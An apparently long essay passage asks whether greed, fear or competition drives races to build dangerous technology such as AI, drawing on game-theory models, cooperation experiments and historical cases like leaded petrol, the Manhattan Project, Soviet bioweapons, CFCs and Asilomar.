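In these models, self-interest protects the public only because whatever would harm the public would also ruin the firms. Suppose instead that an advanced AI system could help terrorists release a disease in a region where neither firm has staff or customers, and that no court or buyer would hold the firms responsible. The hazard to the firms' profits would then be zero, which is below the lower cutoff, so both firms would race. They would race just as hard if the disease killed ten times as many people.

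A disaster that hurts the firms only a little has almost the same result. If it would cost each firm a tenth of its future profits, they would treat a 15 percent yearly risk of disaster like a risk of about 1.5 percent of losing all those profits, which is far too low to slow them down.

Concern for the victims could restrain the firms. With the same 15 percent hazard, and even if a disaster cost the firms nothing, pacing becomes possible once each firm values the victims' loss at about two thirds of its own future profits. If those profits are worth 300 billion dollars and a million people would die, this means valuing each life at 200,000 dollars. At 400,000 dollars, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Most people would presumably value a stranger's life at more than that, so in this example firms would have to be seriously callous to keep racing.

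The moral explanation is therefore much stronger for harms to outsiders than for disasters that would also destroy the people who cause them. The explanation doesn't require greed, since a firm with modest ambitions would also race if it didn't care about the victims. A court that made firms pay for the deaths could restrain them as much as a conscience would.

### Fearing the right amount

A danger that would ruin a company restrains it only if its leaders believe the danger is real. If the true hazard is 25 percent but both firms think it is 5 percent, they will race. Greed could have caused their mistake, but so could honest optimism or a safety team that overlooked something.

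In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that the self-interested case for racing rests on underestimating the risks, overestimating the private benefits and neglecting the alternatives. If this is right, AI companies and governments that race for their own advantage are showing poor judgement even by selfish standards, and would do better for themselves by being more careful.

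The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly how far safety research has progressed and how large the hazard is beyond that point. They need to know the odds of a disaster, but not when it will come. Real developers have to estimate those odds, partly by testing their models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that such tests often cannot predict how a system will behave in the real world. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. If so, developers may be least able to judge the hazard when it is largest, which is when a selfish firm would have the most reason to stop.

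### More firms, and stranger ones

*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh argue that their upper limit on how far a race can go also holds for larger groups if every firm can see the others' decisions and knows that they are all rational. At the limit, the last firm still racing prefers to stop. The firm before it therefore knows that if it stops, the last firm will see this and stop too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first firm.

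But the assumption that everyone is known to be rational becomes less plausible as the group grows. The same paper also models two firms that each suspect the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. If each of ten firms is 90 percent sure that any given rival is rational, and these probabilities are independent, it can be only about 39 percent sure that all nine rivals are.

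A rival who never stops could be greedy, but he could also be a zealot who thinks the technology will save the world, or someone who doesn't believe in the danger. His motive makes little difference to the other developers, who held back because they expected him to do the same.

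## What do experiments show about greed, fear and competition?

Theorists can make the players in a model as greedy or fearful as they like. To test whether people behave like any of these players, researchers give volunteers real money and vary either the situation or the kind of person in it.

### How many people are selfish?

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token it received. Contributing one token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but cost the contributor 0.6. The students said how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three.

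In one experiment, half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others gave. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, reviewed 17 such studies with roughly 7,000 participants and found that about 60 percent were conditional cooperators and 20 percent were free riders.

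A few free riders can greatly reduce cooperation among conditional cooperators. Suppose three AI companies choose their leaders at random from a population in which one person in five is a free rider. The chance that at least one company gets a free rider is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If one does, and that leader cuts safety tests and the other two do the same in response, all three companies will test poorly even though only one has a selfish leader.

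Most people's willingness to cooperate also depends on the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students and online workers play eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Among the students, 25 percent defected in all eight games, 8 percent cooperated in all eight, and 67 percent cooperated in some and defected in others. Of the online workers, 70 percent also did some of each. An observer who saw only one game could have mistaken many of these people for consistently selfish or generous.

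### Is temptation or fear stronger?

Several researchers have tested which payoffs most affect people's choices by varying the temptation gap (what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator) separately from the fear gap (what a player saves by defecting on a defector). None of the experiments below shows that the people who responded to temptation were greedy.

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, used high and low values of T and S in four one-shot games and kept R and P constant. According to Gächter and colleagues' summary, the temptation gap reduced cooperation more than the fear gap did. But participants learned the result of each game before they played the next, so a bad experience could have affected their later choices. Ahn and colleagues also found that people cooperated more if they had previously coordinated successfully with others, especially with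 the same partner each time.

In an experiment with three games, Mantilla found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than temptation did, even when participants kept the same partner and could see how that partner had behaved.

In *Sex, Fear, and Greed* (2003), Simpson predicted that men would respond more strongly to temptation and women to fear, and he designed one game to test each prediction. His experiments supported only the prediction about temptation. In *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself*, Kuwabara suggested that Simpson's fear game had not produced fear, because a player has little reason to expect a partner to defect if the partner would gain nothing by it. Kuwabara designed an asymmetric game in which one player risked exploitation, and the results supported the prediction about fear.

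The dispute is relevant to AI companies because a company that fears its rivals usually fears that they will find cutting corners worthwhile. *Greater Male Variability in Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of data from 8,123 people, found that men and women cooperate equally often on average, so the difference between the sexes doesn't imply that either is more selfish.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the fear gap best explained how often people cooperated in one-shot games, while temptation best explained it when the same players met a fixed number of times. Pooling experiments has therefore not settled whether fear or greed matters more. Mengel concluded that governments would probably achieve more by making cooperation less risky than by making defection less tempting.

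Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data on one-shot games and found that the result depended on which games they included. Of the 73 games, only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation also gave the two players the highest combined payoff. In those 36, neither gap had a significant effect.

They then ran their own experiments, changing one payoff comparison at a time. They raised the temptation gap from 17 to 38 percent of T and the fear gap from 55 to 90 percent of P. They also raised the joint gain, which is how much more each player earns when both cooperate than when both defect (R − P), from 20 to 60 percent of R. In the main experiments, 154 students and 119 online workers played all eight games without learning any results in between, and about 1,600 other online workers played one game each. The table shows the average percentage who cooperated before and after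 each increase.

| What increased | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation gap | 41 → 33 | 54 → 44 | 56 → 55 |
| Fear gap | 38 → 36 | 50 → 48 | 56 → 55 |
| Joint gain | 32 → 42 | 46 → 52 | 52 → 59 |

Temptation made a difference only among people who played all eight games. They could see the payoffs change from one game to the next, and may have felt they ought to respond. The fear gap had no significant effect in any of the three groups, while the joint gain had a significant effect in all of them.

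A purely selfish player would defect however large the joint gain from cooperating was. Increasing that gain was the one change that reliably increased cooperation, and it worked because many participants cared about something besides their own money. A policy that makes careful development more profitable for every company might work in the same way, but only if the companies' leaders also care about something besides money.

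Gächter and colleagues also asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate. When temptation rose, people became less willing to cooperate and expected less cooperation from others. That lower expectation accounted for 21 percent of temptation's effect on the students and 15 percent of its effect on the online workers. Some of the apparent response to temptation may therefore be distrust of others who face the same temptation.

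### An AI race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a situation closer to that of AI companies. They recruited people online, paired them and told each to imagine running a company in a technological race. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each choice also earned a small payment, with the participant's listed first below.

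| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Participant plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who won the 60 percent version after playing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

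In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always played Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always played Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. So at the two higher risk levels, both players would do much better if both stayed Safe. But a player whose rival always played Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at a risk of about 7 percent when the maximum was 60 percent and 10 percent when it was 90 percent.

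Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict play. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their play. A single Unsafe move had only a small downside, which may partly explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. At 10 percent, a level added later, participants played Unsafe significantly more often, 64 percent of the time.

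The two researchers then searched 2,888 choices by 338 people for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that participants tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For someone who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's. A player's move depends on everything that has happened so far, not just the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

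The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). But among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is small and in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. The simpler analyses, which do not separate these cases, show no significant effect of position.

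Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, the most successful strategy was to play Unsafe every time. At 60 percent it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulated people had no character traits such as greed, so the payoffs alone were enough to produce a good deal of Unsafe play. However, the simulation closely matched the participants' behaviour only when it included a lot of randomness.

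The experiment is better evidence of how people race than of why they do. A participant who copied a rival's Unsafe move may have feared losing, wanted to get even or noticed that the move paid well. The researchers measured attitudes to risk but not greed, and a greedy person can be very cautious with money. An Unsafe move reduced the rival's chance of winning, but only the person who made it risked the setback. Participants who played Unsafe were therefore gambling with their own earnings, whereas critics accuse AI companies of gambling with other people's lives.

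Every participant also had one rival and the same prize to win. No group developed the technology alone, so nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) compared people who decided alone with people who traded in a market. Those who decided alone could receive 10 euros if they let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed, and 46 percent took the money. Sellers in the market could bargain with a buyer over how to split 20 euros if the mouse died. When there was one buyer and one seller, 72 percent of sellers agreed to a deal for 10 euros or less, and 76 percent did so when there were several of each.

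The traders had several rounds in which to make a deal, while those who decided alone made one choice, so this apparently strong evidence that markets wear down people's morals may reflect repetition instead. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) separated the two factors in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* and concluded that repetition caused the decline, whether or not there was a market. In that case competition would not be to blame, but the result would still be worrying for an industry whose leaders have to decide repeatedly whether to hold back a model.

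A detail in the design of a single experiment can easily make its result misleading. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They chose 45 of the 95 designs at random and assigned 18,123 online participants to them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147).

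An effect this small is hard to detect without thousands of participants. If half of all people would cut a corner without competition, about 53 percent would do so with it, assuming that willingness follows a bell curve. The true effect also varied widely between experimental designs, so some kinds of competition may do much more harm than average and others none.

These results count against the idea that competition in general corrupts people. They are weaker evidence against the structural explanation of an AI race, which, as the stag hunt illustrates, doesn't require people to become worse. That explanation does require rewards large enough to change what a decent person does, and few participants in an online experiment can have had much to gain.

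### Are greedier people less ethical?

The best experimental support for the moral explanation comes from research on greed as a trait. Seuntjens and colleagues introduced the seven-item Dispositional Greed Scale in *Dispositional Greed* (2015). In their experiments, which had about 300 to 600 participants each, people who scored higher on the scale kept more money when dividing a sum with a stranger and took more from a shared resource.

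Seuntjens and colleagues studied wrongdoing more directly in *Greedy Bastards* (2019). Greedier people found a range of transgressions more acceptable, admitted to committing more of them, and were more willing to take a bribe.

Here the participants faced the same choice, and greed helped predict who would behave badly. Greed could therefore help explain why one company cuts its safety tests when a competitor in the same position does not, but it would not explain why all companies in that position might cut them. It is also not certain that greed causes the bad behaviour, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be greedy. Someone who has taken bribes and got away with it may come to want more money, and people who admit to greed on a questionnaire may also be more willing than most to admit to cheating.

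Greed and competition may also strengthen each other, as motive and situation do in the theoretical models of a race. The finding that greed predicted corruption only where people believed corruption was common gives some support to this idea. To test it, researchers could measure volunteers' greed, randomly assign them to develop a technology either alone or against a rival, and see whether having a rival affected greedier volunteers more. Neither the research on the greed scale nor Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment combines a measure of greed with random assignment to competition.

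### Can volunteers stand in for company leaders?

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people who do small paid tasks online. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, 44 percent were South African and their average age was 28. They received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. Chief executives may not choose Unsafe at the same 56 percent rate.

How often people cooperate depends on who they are. The students in Gächter and colleagues' experiment cooperated in 2.96 of the eight games on average, and the online workers in 3.91. But both groups cooperated less when temptation rose and more when the joint gain rose. The direction of an effect may therefore carry over to the heads of AI companies better than its size, though two groups of volunteers are weak evidence about such an unusual group.

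The small stakes in these experiments are a harder problem. Gächter and colleagues cite two earlier studies suggesting that larger payments change behaviour little in games like these. But no researcher can offer a payment comparable to control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a temptation that large might overcome scruples that a few pounds would not.

Company leaders are also a selected group. If greedy or overconfident people are more likely to be promoted, experiments with ordinary volunteers will make an industry look safer than it is. But executives have boards, lawyers and reputations to worry about, and they have weeks to think over a decision that an online participant had to make within two minutes. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

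Language models are not yet a good substitute for executives either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same AI race, sometimes with a description of the executive whose company they represented. Some models could recall the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Presenting the same game differently could also change their choices. The researchers do not treat the models' choices as a replacement for those of human participants.

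Volunteers are most useful for testing the structural claim that nearly anyone in a certain position would act in much the same way, because nobody selected them for their ambition. To bring the test closer to the dispute about AI, researchers could make a winner's setback in the race also take money from a bystander who had never agreed to play. They could then see how many ordinary people would still play Unsafe to win £2.

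## What do earlier dangerous technologies show?

Industrialists, generals and scientists have made decisions about dangerous technologies with far more than £2 at stake. The same questions apply to each of the five cases below: who gained, what the decision-makers feared, what they knew, what rules they faced, and what changed the outcome. The American chemical company DuPont played a large part in three of the cases and behaved quite differently in each.

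### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in the way fuel burns that limits an engine's power. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil soon worked together to make and sell the additive through a company called Ethyl. An article from Type Investigations (2000) gives the moral explanation that the companies "put lead, a known poison, into gasoline, for profit".

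Scientists from Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to warn General Motors about the danger of tetraethyl lead, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on the companies' private memos. Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though it had no experimental data. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

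Midgley's team had found a better additive than lead, but a cent's worth of lead would treat a gallon of petrol. Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents on every gallon, or about $36 million a year.

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Midgley blamed them for ignoring instructions. The following spring, he told a meeting of chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available cure for engine knock. But he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also worked, and within months of his speech, Frank Howard of Standard Oil privately rated benzene blends equal or superior to leaded petrol.

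So the makers can't claim ignorance, and calling them selfish seems fair because strangers bore the harm. Greed is harder to establish, because the memos show that they wanted a great deal of money but not that no amount would have satisfied them. They also had other motives. According to a history that DuPont's lawyers wrote in 1936, General Motors had feared that oil would run out in about 25 years, and wanted engines that could later switch to alcohol. Competition also played a part. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat the project "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

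But competition didn't force anyone to sell leaded petrol, since Sun Oil was selling petrol with an alcohol additive at the time and another company was selling a benzene blend. This suggests that the people in charge were responsible for the decision to sell it.

The industry's control of research is the best evidence that greed can shape the rules. The US Bureau of Mines tested leaded exhaust on animals under a contract that let General Motors control the results and the timing of their release. In 1926 a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and asked for the research to continue. For the next forty years, nearly all of that research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a certain threshold.

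The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965, reporting that the northern hemisphere's air held a thousand times its natural amount of lead. He then lost his research funding, and members of his university's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him.

Leaded petrol disappeared because regulation and business incentives changed, not because its makers repented. In 1970 Congress ordered deep cuts in car exhaust pollution. Carmakers met the limits with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the converters, so General Motors now had a reason to want lead out of petrol. It had also stopped making money from lead when it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The United States took leaded petrol for cars off the market in 1986. Type Investigations reports that the average level of lead in Americans' blood has since fallen by more than 75 percent.

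### The atomic bomb

DuPont also built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and this time it refused to make a profit. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, it accepted a fee of one dollar and left all patents to the government, so it was not racing for money. Its leaders were partly protecting the company, though. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, and it wanted to avoid that accusation again. It also asked the government to protect it against losses from what the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls "unpredictable hazards".

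Many of the scientists joined out of fear. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could stop the Germans from using theirs. He never imagined that the Allies would drop it on anyone.

By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, so Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why others stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity; people wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop, but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. His ranking of these motives is an impression, because he was writing forty years later and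 had not been allowed to discuss his departure with his colleagues.

The project didn't slow down when the fear of Germany went away, because by then it had other motives and another rival. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rivalry with the Soviets also put a deadline on the first test, in July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and a delay would have meant negotiating without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

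The pace of the work probably mattered too, since similar scientists asked more questions when they were less busy. According to the CERN Courier, the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Scientists in Chicago, who had largely solved their main problems and had time to talk, began to discuss what the bomb would mean after the war and tried to warn policymakers.

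Arthur Compton feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing on an average day. An unselfish person could have accepted that risk, at least if he ignored future generations, but Compton would have been accepting it for everyone on earth without their consent, and his motive would not have been money.

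The number is doubtful. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nobody could have derived it from the Los Alamos analysis. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe told Horgan that ignition was impossible and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Yet Kent could find no attempt by Compton to correct Buck's article.

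Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but physicists could make serious mistakes about their own bombs. Polborn notes that an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

Even Hitler had a selfish reason to worry that a nuclear weapon might ignite the planet. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth under his rule turning into a glowing star. Polborn thinks this contributed to Germany's decision not to build a bomb, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes the decision largely to logistics.

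### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, though it had no shareholders who could profit from it. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in April 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion only a few months before signing. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, in addition to its test site. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, according to *Nuclear blindness*.

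Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, gained from the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how he persuaded the leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw that the army could pay for it to catch up. He supposedly remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists who had worked in the programme said that he wanted power and money to hand out to the researchers he favoured, and that he had no personal interest in weapons.

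A lasting hunger for power would count as greed, so some of the people involved may have been greedy even without private profit. But wanting funds for a neglected science is not obviously a vice. That desire became dangerous because the state rewarded weapons much more readily than medicine, and another ambitious biologist in his place would have faced the same temptation.

Fear also helped the Soviet programme, though some of it was deliberately created. The security service told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, and Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended. Until mid-1971, the Americans also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret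 programme, but Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that these reports made no difference to the Soviet decision.

The security dilemma, in which each side arms because it distrusts the other, explains only part of this. The United States and Britain also distrusted the Soviet Union, yet they gave up their weapons. A better explanation has to include how the Soviet system made decisions. Brezhnev's Politburo left military matters to the defence ministry, and almost nobody outside a small circle knew enough to object. A government willing to lie could also break the treaty easily, because the Americans and Soviets had dropped the on-site inspections proposed in the British draft.

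Any account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork. The decision papers remain secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Even Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the leadership is known mainly through a defector who heard about it from friends and never read it.

A change of leader did not end the programme either. American and British officials pressed Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991 to close it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. Western money to convert the civilian laboratories to peaceful work opened them to outsiders, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg gave his account in 2014.

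### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. This time he could reasonably claim to be serving the public, because CFCs replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire. Nobody knew of any serious danger from CFCs until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

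DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed them to be a threat to health, but it spent the next decade opposing most attempts to restrict them. The United States banned them from most aerosol sprays in 1978. Around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

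DuPont's directors may have been just as interested in money as before. Suppose a kilo of CFCs costs one dollar and a kilo of a safer substitute costs three. A company that switches alone will lose customers to competitors who still sell CFCs. If every company has to switch, customers will pay three dollars, and the company with the best laboratories may earn more than before. DuPont had excellent laboratories. It also had reason to fear that the United States would regulate on its own and leave European producers free to take the market. Historians still argue about how much these calculations mattered compared with the scientific evidence, which became much stronger in those years.

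The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, dealt with both worries. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a nearly complete ban from 1996. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made refusing to join less profitable. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

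Most industries would be harder to change than the CFC industry, where a handful of companies made most of the world's supply, substitutes were within reach, and CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business. And because the companies still sought profit, they solved only the problem that the rules required them to solve. Many of the new refrigerants did not deplete the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

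### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones.

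Conscience was part of the reason. Berg had postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus after colleagues objected in 1971, three years before any agreement existed. But these scientists were also ambitious. They were competing for discoveries and prizes, and several who signed the letter were leaders in the field.

Their situation made restraint unusually easy. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew one another. The pause was short and covered only some experiments. Most of the American scientists depended on public grants, which allowed the National Institutes of Health to enforce the precautions afterwards, from 1976. There was little money to be made yet, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not exist until 1976. The scientists also had selfish reasons to be careful, because their own staff would probably be the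 first to fall ill, and politicians might regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves.

The agreement did not stop the people with the most dangerous plans. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had begun a secret project, code-named Ferment, to make weapons with recombinant DNA even before the scientists met. It was therefore pursuing weapons in the mid-1970s while scientists elsewhere voluntarily paused their work with the same technique. Shortly after the conference, David Baltimore, one of its organisers, suggested an international treaty, but an American arms control official told him that the 1972 convention already covered new biological weapons.

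### Greed and the three tests

| Case | Who gained | What they feared | What they knew | Rules they faced | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | The owners of Ethyl | Competing fuels, a shortage of oil | Lead was poisonous and alternatives existed | A few short-lived local bans | Limits on exhaust, independent research |
| Atomic bomb | The US government, curious scientists | A German bomb, then Soviet power | The German project had ended by late 1944 | Wartime orders and secrecy | Nothing stopped it before it was used |
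| Soviet biological weapons | Military officials, favoured scientists | A secret American programme | Senior officials probably knew there was none | A treaty without inspections | Defectors, the Soviet collapse and foreign money, but only in part |
| CFCs | Chemical companies and their customers | Cheaper competitors, one-sided regulation | Little before 1974, then more each year | National limits, then a treaty | The same limits for all the main producers |
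| Recombinant DNA | Ambitious researchers | Infection, outside regulation | The risks were uncertain | None at first, then conditions on grants | A pause, then enforceable precautions |

Five chosen cases cannot show how often greed is to blame. Replacing the bomb and recombinant DNA with asbestos and cigarettes would make greed look like the usual cause. Historians can also read what the lead companies told each other in private, while the Soviet files are mostly closed, so greed may look clearest in the lead case partly because the evidence is better.

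The atomic bomb is only one case, but it refutes the claim that dangerous technology always requires greed, because fear of Germany was enough to start the work. If greed includes a government's desire for power, it may fairly describe Groves's plans against the Soviets, but it doesn't fit Rotblat, who wanted a bomb only so that nobody would use one.

Whether greed is enough to produce dangerous technology, given the money and skill to act on it, seems to depend on the rules. DuPont wanted profits in both 1923 and 1988. In 1923 the way to get them was to rush tetraethyl lead, a poisonous gasoline additive, to market, but by 1988 the company could do well by giving up CFCs. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont had different directors in 1988 and much better evidence of harm. Greed can also shape the rules, since the lead industry used its money to keep them weak for decades.

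For lead and CFCs, new rules made more difference than new people. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb from being built, and Yeltsin's promise did not close the military laboratories. But individuals could matter a great deal when they were in a position to change what everyone else did, as Berg was in 1974 and Ovchinnikov a few years earlier.

The owners of Ethyl were also in such a position. At a government conference in 1925, Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, urged the industry to drop lead and find another way to stop knocking. General Motors and its partners controlled the patents, so if they had followed her advice, for years no American competitor could lawfully have sold leaded petrol. Rotblat had no such power, because other physicists could do his work.

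## What has driven AI developers so far?

The heads of AI companies tend to describe their position as more like Rotblat's than like that of Ethyl's owners. They say that if they stopped, somebody else would do the work. That may be true, but people who wanted to carry on for the money would say the same thing, so the decisions these executives make are better evidence of their motives than their explanations are.

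A developer driven by greed should take larger risks when it has more to gain, while one driven by competitive pressure should take larger risks when its rivals are close. These predictions differ only when a developer has much to gain and weak rivals, or little to gain and close rivals.

| | Rivals far behind | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain** | Both predict caution | Greed predicts caution, competition predicts risk |
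| **Much to gain** | Greed predicts risk, competition predicts caution | Both predict risk |

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had close rivals and enormous sums to gain, so either greed or competition could explain almost any risk they took. Their earlier years are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. But a founder who has little to gain today may hope to gain a great deal later, and outsiders can't see those hopes as easily as they can see earnings.

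### A charity to beat Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public mainly through Musk's later lawsuit. A fuller copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes Altman's plan for a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and its developers would receive "startup-like compensation".

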